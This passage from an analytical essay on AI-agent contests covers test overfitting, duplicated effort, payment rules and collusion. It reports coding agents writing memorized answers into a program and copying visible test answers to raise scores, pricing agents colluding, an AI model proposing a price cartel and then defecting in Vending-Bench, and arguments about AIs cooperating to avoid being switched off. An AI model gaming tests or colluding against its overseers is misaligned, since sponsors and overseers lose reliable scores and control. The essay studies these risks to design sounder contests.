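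Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes real differences in quality from luck. If the versions differ in quality, testing many of them helps a company find a better one, which is part of a leaderboard's purpose. Only the lucky part of the score is misleading, and it fades as new votes arrive. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, as of April 2026, companies may still test several private versions, but the winner's score stays marked as preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release. This addresses the luck but doesn't help a small company that can afford to build only one version.

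### Twelve runs on the same problem

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents could see the test. The goal was a program for an app that helps people memorize the Quran. The program had to take a rough machine transcript of a recitation, identify the verses, and mark where each began and ended. It also had to reject recordings that weren't recitations. The score added up the errors on these three tasks, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

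The team gave the job to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent had three separate runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. In each run, the agent edited the program, scored it on 258 recordings, kept the change if the score improved, and repeated.

All six runs arrived at the same general method. The Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, describing the remaining errors as unwinnable. The Codex runs went on for up to 30 experiments and wrote between 19 and 41 individual verse numbers per run into the program as answers. One program had a rule that matched a single garbled transcript to its correct verse. The instructions didn't forbid this, and the scoring program made it easy by printing the right answer after each mistake.

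The researchers then did six more runs in which the agents could see only 151 of the recordings. The other 107 formed a hidden test, and the researchers told both agents about it. The scoring program no longer printed correct answers. They also kept each run's files separate, because one agent had read another's unfinished work. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
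|---|---|---|
| First six runs, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Answers written into each program | 0 | 19–41 |
| Next six runs, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Next six runs, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Hidden recordings, without the rejection task | 0.121 | 0.085 |

No program in the second set contained memorized answers, but Codex's scores on the visible recordings were still far too good. Lower scores are better, and its score on the hidden recordings was on average twelve times as high. Most of this gap came from one run that failed to reject a recording that wasn't a recitation. The hidden test had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the run's score. On the other two tasks, Codex did better than Claude. Its extra tuning had neither improved nor worsened its results on new recordings.

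Three runs per agent on one problem can't show that either agent has a lasting tendency to memorize. The team also changed four things at once, so nobody can tell which one stopped the memorizing. The best hidden scores were 0.0793 for a Codex run and 0.0796 for a Claude run, a difference too small to rank them on 107 recordings. The team used the hidden scores to choose the program it put into the app, so that program's score probably makes it look slightly better than it is. But the app's old program scored 0.760, and luck can't explain a difference that large.

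### Agents that submit thousands of times

Codex took about a minute per experiment. At that pace, a single agent could test more than 40,000 versions in a month, more than all the entrants in Roelofs's largest contest combined. Habit probably also protected people from overfitting, since they mostly chose from a short list of familiar methods. An agent can write hundreds of special cases that a person would find too tedious to write.

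Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether AI agents lose this protection. They had Claude agents build models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. A second agent, without access to the test, largely succeeded in reproducing the results from descriptions of 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text). A description that short can't contain many facts about individual test items, so most of the first agent's gains had to be real.

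The agents also did at least as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best. But when they could read the test data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, the score was more than 10 percent better than on fresh data at 38 of the 102 points where it improved. These false gains disappeared when a second agent worked from a short description.

The runs in which agents learned only whether they had improved allowed 50 submissions, so they don't show what happens after thousands, but the accompanying formula gives some idea. With 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and seven improvements, it guarantees that the last model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy. With 5,000 submissions, that margin would be 7.1 points if the agent still improved only seven times, and about 19 points if it improved 70 times. Failed attempts reveal little,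 so a sponsor should worry more about how many small improvements it confirms than about how many entries it receives.

A longer experiment supports this. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), Sun, Zeng and colleagues had a small language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and checked them all on the same test. Under the least reliable of the usual methods, 20.7 percent of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Sun's team then told the model only which change it had accepted, if any, and demanded stronger evidence as the search went on. This method accepted no false improvements, and its final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best one from any other method. The false improvements apparently did little harm to the classifiers, but anyone who believed the scores would have overestimated the progress.

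Agents are much less reliable when they can see the answers and somebody keeps asking for a higher score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a study of 13 agents on 34 tasks, in which a user repeatedly pressed each agent for a higher score on a test with visible answers. In 403 runs, agents raised the score through shortcuts, mostly copying the answers or training on them, that didn't improve their hidden results. Stronger models did this more often. Explicitly telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped it, although a similar rule had done little in Prasad's experiments.

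So thousands of submissions needn't ruin a contest if the test is large, its answers stay hidden, and feedback is sparse. Repeated submissions are riskiest when the test is small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and had acknowledged the risk.

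A sponsor with plenty of data can avoid reusing a test. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, entrants wrote programs to predict which questions an AI system would answer correctly. The organizers scored each submission on a new sample of up to 1,000 unreleased results. This makes it harder to fit an entry to particular questions, but an agent could submit the same program hundreds of times until it got an easy sample. The organizers planned a final round of scoring after the deadline, which would remove the advantage of resubmitting if it used new questions and ignored the earlier scores.

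## Duplicated effort and how payment rules change it

Repeated work is sometimes useful. For example, rerunning a winning program can change the sponsor's decision. But when fifty entrants find the same improvement, forty-nine of the discoveries add almost nothing.

Repeated attempts at a hard problem can be useful or wasteful, depending on how independent they are. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. Ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one solution, so the failed attempts are worth paying for. Ten attempts that follow the same steps succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at 20 percent.

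In the spending model described earlier, the entrants in a large field together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth, whether their work is similar or different.

### What similarity costs

Most entrants are neither independent nor identical. Let r be the correlation between the quality of any two entries, and suppose quality is normally distributed. An entry's quality, in standard deviations above average, is then

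√r·Z + √(1 − r)·e,

where Z is a part that all entrants share, such as a blind spot in their base model, and e is a part that belongs to one entrant. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because Z is the same for everyone, a sponsor who picks the best entry is only picking a high e. The gain from picking the best is therefore the gain for independent entrants multiplied by √(1 − r).

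| Entrants | Expected best, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

With a correlation of 0.8 between entrants, 100 entrants are worth roughly 5 independent ones, and 1,000 are worth about 8.

Adding base models helps much more than adding entrants. Suppose 100 entrants use five unrelated base models, 20 on each, and the correlation is 0.8 between entrants on the same model and zero otherwise. The expected best is about 1.9, compared with 1.45 for 1,000 entrants on a single model. A sponsor might do better by limiting the number of entrants per base model than by advertising more widely, if different companies' models really are different.

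### How alike the models are

Language models differ less than one might hope, and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

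Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. In the smaller group, having the same developer was associated with an increase of about 2 points in agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of more than 5 points. A sponsor who admits only the strongest models may therefore get a less varied field.

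Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models appear to share an error. That could also explain part of the link with accuracy.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so a contest that can recognize a correct answer could reach that score, but 15 random guessers would do about as well if each question had four options.

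Answering requests that have no single right answer is closer to searching for new ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. One model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a phone case.

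*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes those figures look less dramatic. The original study's baseline was responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. The reanalysis instead used pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, which typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from writing about the same subject in the same format. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

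The reanalysis also found plenty of repetition. Of 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, so human writers might repeat it too. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Rewording the request reduced the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified from 48 percent to about 35 percent, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A sponsor could easily try something similar by giving entrants different starting instructions.

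None of these percentages can stand in for r in the formula, because two entrants may have the same idea and carry it out with very different success, or have different ideas that work equally well. To estimate r, a sponsor would have to compare the quality of the same entrants' work across many problems.

### Research agents that repeat each other

Experiments with research agents show the duplication more directly. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) had agents improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. As in Parameter Golf, the score was prediction error in bits per byte, so lower was better. The starting program scored 0.998.

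In one arrangement, six agents worked without seeing each other's results. In the full system, six similar agents and three analysts shared their results, criticized proposals and regrouped when progress stalled. The table also includes two partial versions of that system and a single agent.

| Arrangement | Experiments | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Six isolated agents | 50 | 0.9833 |
| Shared results, teams fixed in advance | 71 | 0.9833 |
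| Shared results, no discussion | 50 | 0.9814 |
| One agent | 50 | 0.9790 |
| Full team | 71 | 0.9777 |

Five of the six isolated agents found the same first improvement, halving the amount of text in each training step, within their first two experiments. Gao's team estimates that about a third of the 50 experiments were duplicates. Later the agents found different improvements, but nobody could combine them because they were in incompatible programs.

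The full team ran more experiments, but this doesn't explain its lead, because it had reached its best score by about its 45th experiment. Each row is a single run, but two further runs of the full team ended at 0.9780 and 0.9795, still well ahead of the isolated agents. The isolated group also had no analysts, which may account for some of the difference.

One agent with all 50 experiments beat six isolated agents that split the 50 between them. Each of the six had only about eight experiments, too few to build much on its own results. The comparison is a little unfair to contests, because each owner normally brings a separate budget. Six owners who each paid for 50 experiments would probably have done better, at six times the cost.

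Coordination helped more on some tasks than on others. On a task to predict which drugs block a channel in the heart, the isolated agents scored 0.853, where higher is better, and the full team averaged the same over three runs. On a task about signals between cells, the full team scored 0.924 and the isolated agents 0.435. Bigger teams didn't always do better. On the language-model task, a team of two matched the team of nine, while a team of 14 did worse than either.

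Sharing notes doesn't reliably prevent agents from duplicating work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) describes a run in which two agents rewriting a software library in assembly code built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature too, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

Zhang's team added an agent that read all the workers' results and assigned each worker a different experiment. This agent used less than 0.6 percent of the system's tokens. In tests that restarted from the same point, progress was slower on average without the assignments. Reducing duplication this way takes few tokens, but it lets one agent decide what all the others try, which an open contest is partly meant to avoid.

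A lone agent can also start repeating itself. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents that repeatedly edited a program and kept the edits that raised its score. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the text of the accepted edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, the gains on the agents' own test were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on separate tests. The separate tests covered somewhat different skills, which may explain some of that gap.

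A sponsor who compared only code would miss this kind of repetition. He et al. compared descriptions of each edit's purpose. Their remedy favoured neglected kinds of change, rejected proposals too similar to recently accepted ones, and undid recent work when the gap between the tests grew too large. It prevented 69 percent of the loss of variety without noticeably slowing progress.

### Secret or public entries

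The obvious way to stop entrants from repeating each other is to publish their work during the contest. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* with human programmers on TopCoder, the contest platform in their earlier study of crowded fields. The programmers had to write a fast, accurate program for labelling genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School.

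In one experiment, 733 people were randomly divided into three groups of nearly equal size and skill. Each group competed for two weeks for $2,000 in prizes, paid in two weekly rounds. In the first group, entrants could see each other's scores but not their code, and the top five shared the money. In the second, entrants could read each submission as soon as it arrived. Half of that group's prize money went to the top five and half to the people whose earlier work the top five credited. The third group kept its code secret for the first week and published everything in the second.

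| | Secret until the end | Public in week two | Public throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Top final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Publication discouraged effort. Fewer people took part, and survey respondents reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the secret group. But the participants who could see each other's work made good use of it. Of the 33 who submitted under full publication, 30 had looked at other people's solutions, about 34 each. The group concentrated on the more promising approaches and produced the best program with less than a third as many submissions as the secret group.

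Each arrangement had only one trial, so a single exceptional entrant could have determined the top score. The third group scored between the other two on every measure except the median, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The groups also divided the prize differently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of publication from the effect of paying for reuse. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that publication will always give a better result. If the best approach hasn't been tried yet, trying eight fewer approaches could outweigh faster progress on the known ones.

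The balance may be different for AI entrants, because publication would discourage them less if compute were free, and they can read hundreds of submissions quickly. But they can also all follow the leader quickly, as they did in Parameter Golf.

### Progress prizes

A contest with progress prizes pays for improvements made during the contest as well as for the final result. Netflix, for instance, awarded two progress prizes of $50,000 each to leading teams, which had to publish their methods. The money compensates teams for sharing methods that rivals can build on, so fewer entrants have to rediscover them.

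But progress prizes encourage agents to race for obvious improvements. If Gao's six isolated agents had competed for a progress prize, five of them would have claimed the same improvement almost at once, and the sponsor would have paid whichever finished first. It would have been paying for speed, since it was nearly certain to get that improvement anyway.

Entrants may also split one improvement into several submissions. If each new record earns $1,000, an entrant who makes a program 3 percent faster can publish the gain in three steps and collect $3,000. Paying $1,000 for each percentage point removes that incentive, but the sponsor may then pay for many small apparent gains that are only measurement noise.

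If an apparent improvement was less than twice the usual random variation between runs, Gao's team repeated the experiment and accepted the change only if both runs beat the previous best. This doubles the number of runs needed to test a small improvement, but here the repetition is useful.

### Paying for reproductions

Entrants have little reason to check a rival's work if only new results earn money. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes paying them to do it. In this design, agents with different owners post models, settings, scores and attempted reproductions on a shared board. Intermediate results can earn rewards, and when one agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both receive a payment.

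This rewards the original entrant for explaining the work clearly and lets everyone else see which experiments they don't need to run. Oyama's team has not yet tested this proposal.

The rule could also create a new form of duplication. If a reproduction costs $1 of compute and pays $5, agents will keep reproducing easy results long after people have stopped doubting them. A sponsor could limit each result to one or two paid checks and offer more for results that affect its decision. Because the rule pays only for successful reproductions, a checker who proves a result wrong earns nothing and may prefer to report success.

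Oyama and colleagues also warn that agents might flood the board with fabricated results, or that a submitter and a reproducer might collude. The sponsor could make this harder by choosing the reproducer at random and rerunning some of the checks itself.

### Paying for what each entry adds

Another approach is to pay each entrant its marginal contribution, meaning how much worse the sponsor's result would be without that entry. This discourages duplication because removing one of two identical entries doesn't change the result, so neither earns anything.

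Suppose a faster program is worth $6,000 to a sponsor, and each attempt to write it has a 50 percent chance of success. One attempt is worth $3,000 on average. A second, independent attempt raises the chance of success to 75 percent and so adds $1,500. If the second attempt uses the same method and always succeeds or fails with the first, it adds nothing.

With an ordinary $6,000 prize, split equally if both entrants succeed, the second entrant has a 25 percent chance of winning alone and a 25 percent chance of sharing if it makes an independent attempt, so it expects $2,250. If it duplicates the first entrant's attempt, it has a 50 percent chance of sharing and expects $1,500. Under marginal payment, an entrant earns $6,000 if it alone succeeds and nothing otherwise.

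| Second attempt | Value added | Expected share of an ordinary prize | Expected marginal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $1,500 | $2,250 | $1,500 |
| Same method | $0 | $1,500 | $0 |

If an attempt costs $1,000, the ordinary prize makes both kinds of attempt worthwhile, but marginal payment makes only the independent kind worthwhile. Marginal payment therefore rewards repetition only when it is useful, and the sponsor doesn't have to judge whether two methods are alike.

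The drawback is that owners take on more risk. If both attempts succeed, neither owner is paid, even though the sponsor has a program worth $6,000. An owner who can't tell what rivals are doing may decide not to enter. Entrants would also want to keep their work secret, since a rival who copied a successful entry would reduce the original owner's payment to zero.

The sponsor could protect the original by crediting whoever submitted first, but that brings back the race for obvious improvements. It could instead use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each entry's contribution over every order in which the entries could have arrived. Two identical entries would earn $3,000 each. But if one owner submitted a second copy, the three entries would earn $2,000 each and that owner would collect $4,000. Buterin's payment by best-fitting combination doesn't reward an exact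 copy in this way.

Marginal payment can also cost the sponsor too much when entries depend on each other. Suppose one entrant designs a better model that is too large for the rules, and another finds a way to compress it. The two entries are worth $6,000 together and nothing separately. Removing either one loses the full $6,000, so the sponsor owes each entrant $6,000, or $12,000 in total. An owner who had done both parts could enter them under two names and be paid twice.

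Marginal payment works poorly if the sponsor will use only one entry. The winner then earns the difference in value between first and second place, and everyone else earns nothing. As the medical-imaging contests showed, that difference is often smaller than the error in the scores. Marginal payment makes more sense for forecasts or sets of independent improvements, where the sponsor can combine many entries and test what it loses by leaving each one out.

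## Whether competing AI systems collude

An owner who enters a contest under two names can have the two entries help each other. Separate owners can agree to do the same, and their agents might collude without telling them. The sponsor would then be paying for the contest, unaware that the entrants had stopped competing.

### What entrants could agree to do

The simplest way for entrants to collude is to agree to do very little work. In the spending model described earlier, four entrants competing for a prize of 100 together spend 75 on runs of an AI system and keep 25 as profit. If all four agree to submit after one cheap run each, one of them still wins, and together they keep almost the whole 100. The sponsor pays the full prize and gets hardly anything for it.

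Entrants who often compete against each other can take turns winning. In each contest, one submits a modest entry and the others deliberately submit worse ones. Construction firms have long rigged public tenders this way. A sponsor will struggle to spot it from the results, because a list of different winners looks like healthy competition.

Competing agents can also share exploits. An agent that finds a flaw in the scoring rule would normally keep it secret, since a rival with the same exploit would tie for first place. Sharing makes more sense if the contest has many prizes, or if one implausibly high score would prompt an inspection while twenty similar scores would look like real progress.

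Finally, if the sponsor uses some entrants to check others, they can vouch for one another's false results and leave the sponsor believing that the work has been checked. Oyama's team saw this risk in paying for reproductions.

An agreement to put in little effort works only if nearly every entrant joins, because a single hard-working entrant would win the prize and show the sponsor that better work was possible. Collusion in which agents vouch for each other's work may need only two participants.

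### When an agreement lasts

An entrant in a low-effort agreement always has an incentive to break it, since a little extra work would beat rivals who have done almost none. The prospect of losing later rounds might stop it, if the others would respond by competing properly from then on.

Let C be what an entrant earns per round under the agreement, D what it earns in the round when it defects, and P what it earns per round once everyone competes. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. Keeping the agreement forever is worth C/(1 − δ), while breaking it is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). The agreement can last only if the first is at least as large as the second, which means

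δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With a prize of 100 and four entrants, each entrant averages 25 per round under the agreement, because it wins a quarter of the time at almost no cost. A defector earns nearly 100. Under competition, each entrant earns the 6.25 calculated earlier. The threshold is therefore 75/93.75, or 0.80. With 20 entrants, it is 95/99.75, or about 0.95.

| Entrants | Earned per round by colluding | Earned per round by competing | Lowest weight on the future | Rounds they must expect |
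|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 25 | 6.25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 |

In this model, the threshold for n entrants is n/(n + 1). In the last column, δ is only the chance that the same entrants will meet again under the same rules. An agreement among four entrants can then last only if they expect at least five rounds, including the current one, and an agreement among a hundred only if they expect at least 101. If the contest will never recur, δ is zero and no agreement of this kind can last.

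A known final round should have a similar effect. Agents have nothing to lose by defecting in the last round, so they all expect defection there. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But people in experiments often cooperate until close to the end, so a sponsor shouldn't rely on this too heavily.

Slow detection helps the sponsor too. If the others take two rounds to notice a defector, the defector collects the full prize twice, and the threshold for four entrants rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Taking turns is a little harder to sustain than splitting the wins by chance. The entrant that has just won must wait longest for its next turn, so it has the most to gain from cheating, and four entrants would need a weight of about 0.86.

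Entrants have no motive for low effort if the sponsor supplies the compute and they can't use it for anything else. They save nothing by leaving it idle, so colluding and competing both earn them 25 a round, and the threshold reaches 1. The compute credits in the 2026 contests may have given some of this protection, but only against low effort, because free compute doesn't make an exploit less useful to an entrant.

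All of this assumes that each entrant wants the prize for itself. If four entrants each valued a rival's winnings half as much as their own, the threshold would fall from 0.80 to about 0.62. If they valued a rival's winnings as much as their own, nobody would gain by defecting, and they could collude even if there were only one round. A hundred agents working for one owner are in that position, and a hundred copies of a model that all favour the same outcome might be as well. The reassuring result in the last row of the table therefore applies only if the agents behind the hundred accounts are rivals.

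### Drexler's conditions

Drexler devoted a short chapter of his 2019 report to collusion and republished most of it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He wanted to get trustworthy answers from a group of question-answering systems far more capable than people, without trusting any one of them. This only works if the systems don't collude to deceive whoever is asking. He listed six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder. The last column applies them to contests.

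| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude | In a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Open entry brings many, but one owner may run several |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Low effort needs everybody, vouching may need two |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Many entrants share a base model |
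| Communication | Free | Through a few limited channels | Depends on whether entries and messages are public |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible | A live leaderboard shows every move |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the circumstances | Systems lack shared knowledge | Published rules tell entrants a good deal |

Drexler argues that a sensible designer would choose most of the conditions that make collusion harder for other reasons. Varied systems propose better answers than identical ones, and varied critics catch more mistakes. A fixed model that keeps no memory between problems gives more stable results, and it also makes each decision effectively a one-off, so δ in the formula above is close to zero. If an agent keeps notes between contests, or its owner remembers for it, future contests matter again and δ rises.

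Publishing entries during a contest can speed up progress, as it did for Boudreau and Lakhani's programmers, but it also lets rivals communicate freely and watch each other's moves. A sponsor who worries about collusion, and not just wasted effort, therefore has a reason to keep entries secret.

The condition about defectors is probably the most useful in practice, because the sponsor can set it by choosing who checks what. Suppose 20 of a contest's 100 entrants have formed a ring to approve each other's results. If one randomly chosen entrant checks each claim, a false claim from the ring goes to another member 19 percent of the time. If three check it, and a single objection sends the claim to a person, all three are members only about 0.6 percent of the time, or about 12 percent if half of the entrants have joined. If submitters could pick their own checkers, the ring could get every false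 claim approved.

That calculation assumes the other 80 entrants can recognize a false claim. If they run on the same base model and share its blind spots, three checkers may catch few more false claims than one.

Copies of the same model are the hardest case for Drexler's argument. One critic said that copies would have no reason to betray each other and that nobody knows how to build copies that would. Drexler replied that a designer should often treat a set of copies as one source of information. He also suggested restrictions that might work even on copies. Copies can't coordinate using facts they learned after being copied if they can't exchange those facts, and they can't time a joint action without a shared clock. An auditor can also restart a copy from a saved state repeatedly, under different circumstances, to see whether its account changes.

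### Could smarter systems agree anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the main objection to Drexler in an online discussion. He imagined twenty systems much smarter than the designer who had set them against each other, all of which would do better by cooperating. He thought it showed some hubris to expect them to stay trapped in that competition, because they would find any way out that existed, including ones the designer hadn't thought of.

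Yudkowsky proposes a way for the systems to collude without exchanging messages. Each system could consider the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. People couldn't join the arrangement because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning well enough.

This objection applies to the formula as well as to the list of conditions. The formula gives a defector D because it holds the other entrants' choices fixed while one entrant decides. If all the entrants reason alike, one that decides to defect should expect the others to defect in the same round. Its choice is then between C and P, and C is larger. Collusion would therefore hold even in a single round, with any number of entrants and no communication between them.

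Drexler's first reply concerned the burden of proof. He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so describing one that fails doesn't refute him. Someone who rejects the whole approach has to show that nearly every arrangement fails, which requires something close to a theorem. Another participant thought this standard unhelpful, since people still have to decide which approaches are likely to work. That objection seems more relevant to a sponsor, who needs to know whether the contest it is running is safe, not only whether a safe design exists.

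His second reply was that Yudkowsky had assumed too much by talking about "entities" at all. He had already given the example of a translator, a capable system with no aims of its own, and he now added large language models. He argued that training a model to predict text can give it wide knowledge, and even the ability to simulate agents, without giving it a stake in what happens, and that a system with no stake has nothing to gain from conspiring.

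Yudkowsky allowed that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would still matter once someone else had built stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler answered that systems limited to bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering design, planning, and testing defences by attacking them. He argued that people could use those systems to get the world ready before the stronger ones arrived.

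Yudkowsky also thought it dangerous to have AIs police each other, because they must think about other minds and about deception. He preferred one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. A contest falls between the two, because an entrant trying to speed up a kernel doesn't need to think about its rivals, but a critic looking for fraud in the entries can hardly avoid thinking about the entrants.

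One commentator found Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of carefully arranged systems, but agreed with Yudkowsky about unrestricted two-player games such as debate, where collusion seemed close to certain once the players were capable enough. The commentator preferred to use AI where a wrong answer can't be accepted, as in a search program that takes hints about where to look but checks the solution itself. Contests for proofs or delivery routes also have this property, so colluding entrants can withhold a good answer but can't get a false one accepted.

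### Whether different goals make enemies

Two other participants debated whether AIs with different goals would be natural allies or enemies. One said that two agents with different plans for the world are in a zero-sum conflict because each wants control of the same resources, so any alliance would last only until one could overpower the other. On this view, the agents have no more reason to side with each other than with people.

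The other participant pointed out that the conflict between the two AIs isn't zero-sum if people might switch both off. If being in control is worth 1 to each AI and not being in control is worth 0, a coin toss for control is worth 0.5 to each, while being switched off is worth 0 to both. No outcome in a zero-sum game is worse for both players than another, but here being switched off is worse for both than the coin toss, so the AIs have a common interest in avoiding it.

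The first participant accepted the arithmetic but objected that the set-up did not treat people as a third player. With three players of roughly equal strength, the participant argued, an AI is as likely to ally with people as with the other AI. The second replied that this changed the question, which had been whether two AIs facing a threat from people would betray each other. Most of the disagreement is about how much power people would still have, and neither side offered evidence about that.

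Entrants competing for a prize have a common interest in spending less on the contest, and they can recognize this without sharing any goal. Suppose four entrants compete for a prize of 100 and together spend 75 on compute. Only one can win the prize, but the contest isn't zero-sum, because all four would be better off if they all spent less.

Yudkowsky and Drexler each rely on assumptions they haven't shown to be true. Yudkowsky's argument requires systems that have goals beyond their current task and can predict one another accurately without help. Drexler's requires designers who can keep systems truly different and control what passes between them for as long as the systems are in use. It also requires at least one system that will report dishonest checkers and a person who will take the report seriously.

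### Experiments with prices

Most of the evidence on AI collusion comes from simulated markets, where economists can calculate competitive prices and check whether the programs charge more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this work back to Calvano and colleagues, who in 2020 had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs used Q-learning, a method that updates its estimates of how rewarding each action is in each situation by trial and error. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages. When one program undercut the others, the others cut their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. Much the same threat holds an agreement together in the formula.

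Those programs weren't very practical, because they often needed long training in the particular market and a competitor could have exploited them. Language models need no such training, and a firm can instruct them in plain language. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore repeated the exercise with pricing agents built on language models. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, apparently in part to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above that level prices rose.

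This is some evidence that AI systems can reach a joint result without talking. It supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the agents could watch each other's prices over repeated rounds and learn what the others would tolerate. They didn't have to work out a stranger's reasoning in a single meeting.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes behavior closer to taking turns at winning. The agents chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market between themselves. A sponsor who ran several contests at once might see something similar, with each entrant putting its effort into one contest and ignoring the others. Some of this would be harmless, since it makes sense for entrants to work on what they do best. It would be harmful if an entrant stayed out of a contest where it would have forced the winner to try harder.

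### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has published a series of experiments in which the models can communicate with each other. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each start with a vending machine at the same location and try to make as much money as they can over a simulated year. Сизов (2026) explains in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the July 2026 run, that the models could email each other under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones. They could also write to a "management" address, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but no action ever followed.

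The three models in that run were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a TechCrunch summary quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Overnight, Opus's water sales fell to zero. Opus wrote to Sol to complain but decided not to report Sol, reasoning that it had competed rather than committed fraud. Opus then matched the price of $2.14, and Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. Contest organizers who let entrants challenge each other can expect similarly weak complaints.

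The incident fits the formula quite well. At $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents on a bottle, which averages about 22 cents per customer at the location when the three sellers split the customers evenly. If Sol charged a cent less, it could win every customer and make 64 cents on each. If the others then only matched the new price, Sol would go back to a third of the customers and earn one cent less per bottle than under the agreement. Matching is therefore a weak punishment for breaking the agreement, and Calvano's much simpler programs punished defection more harshly.

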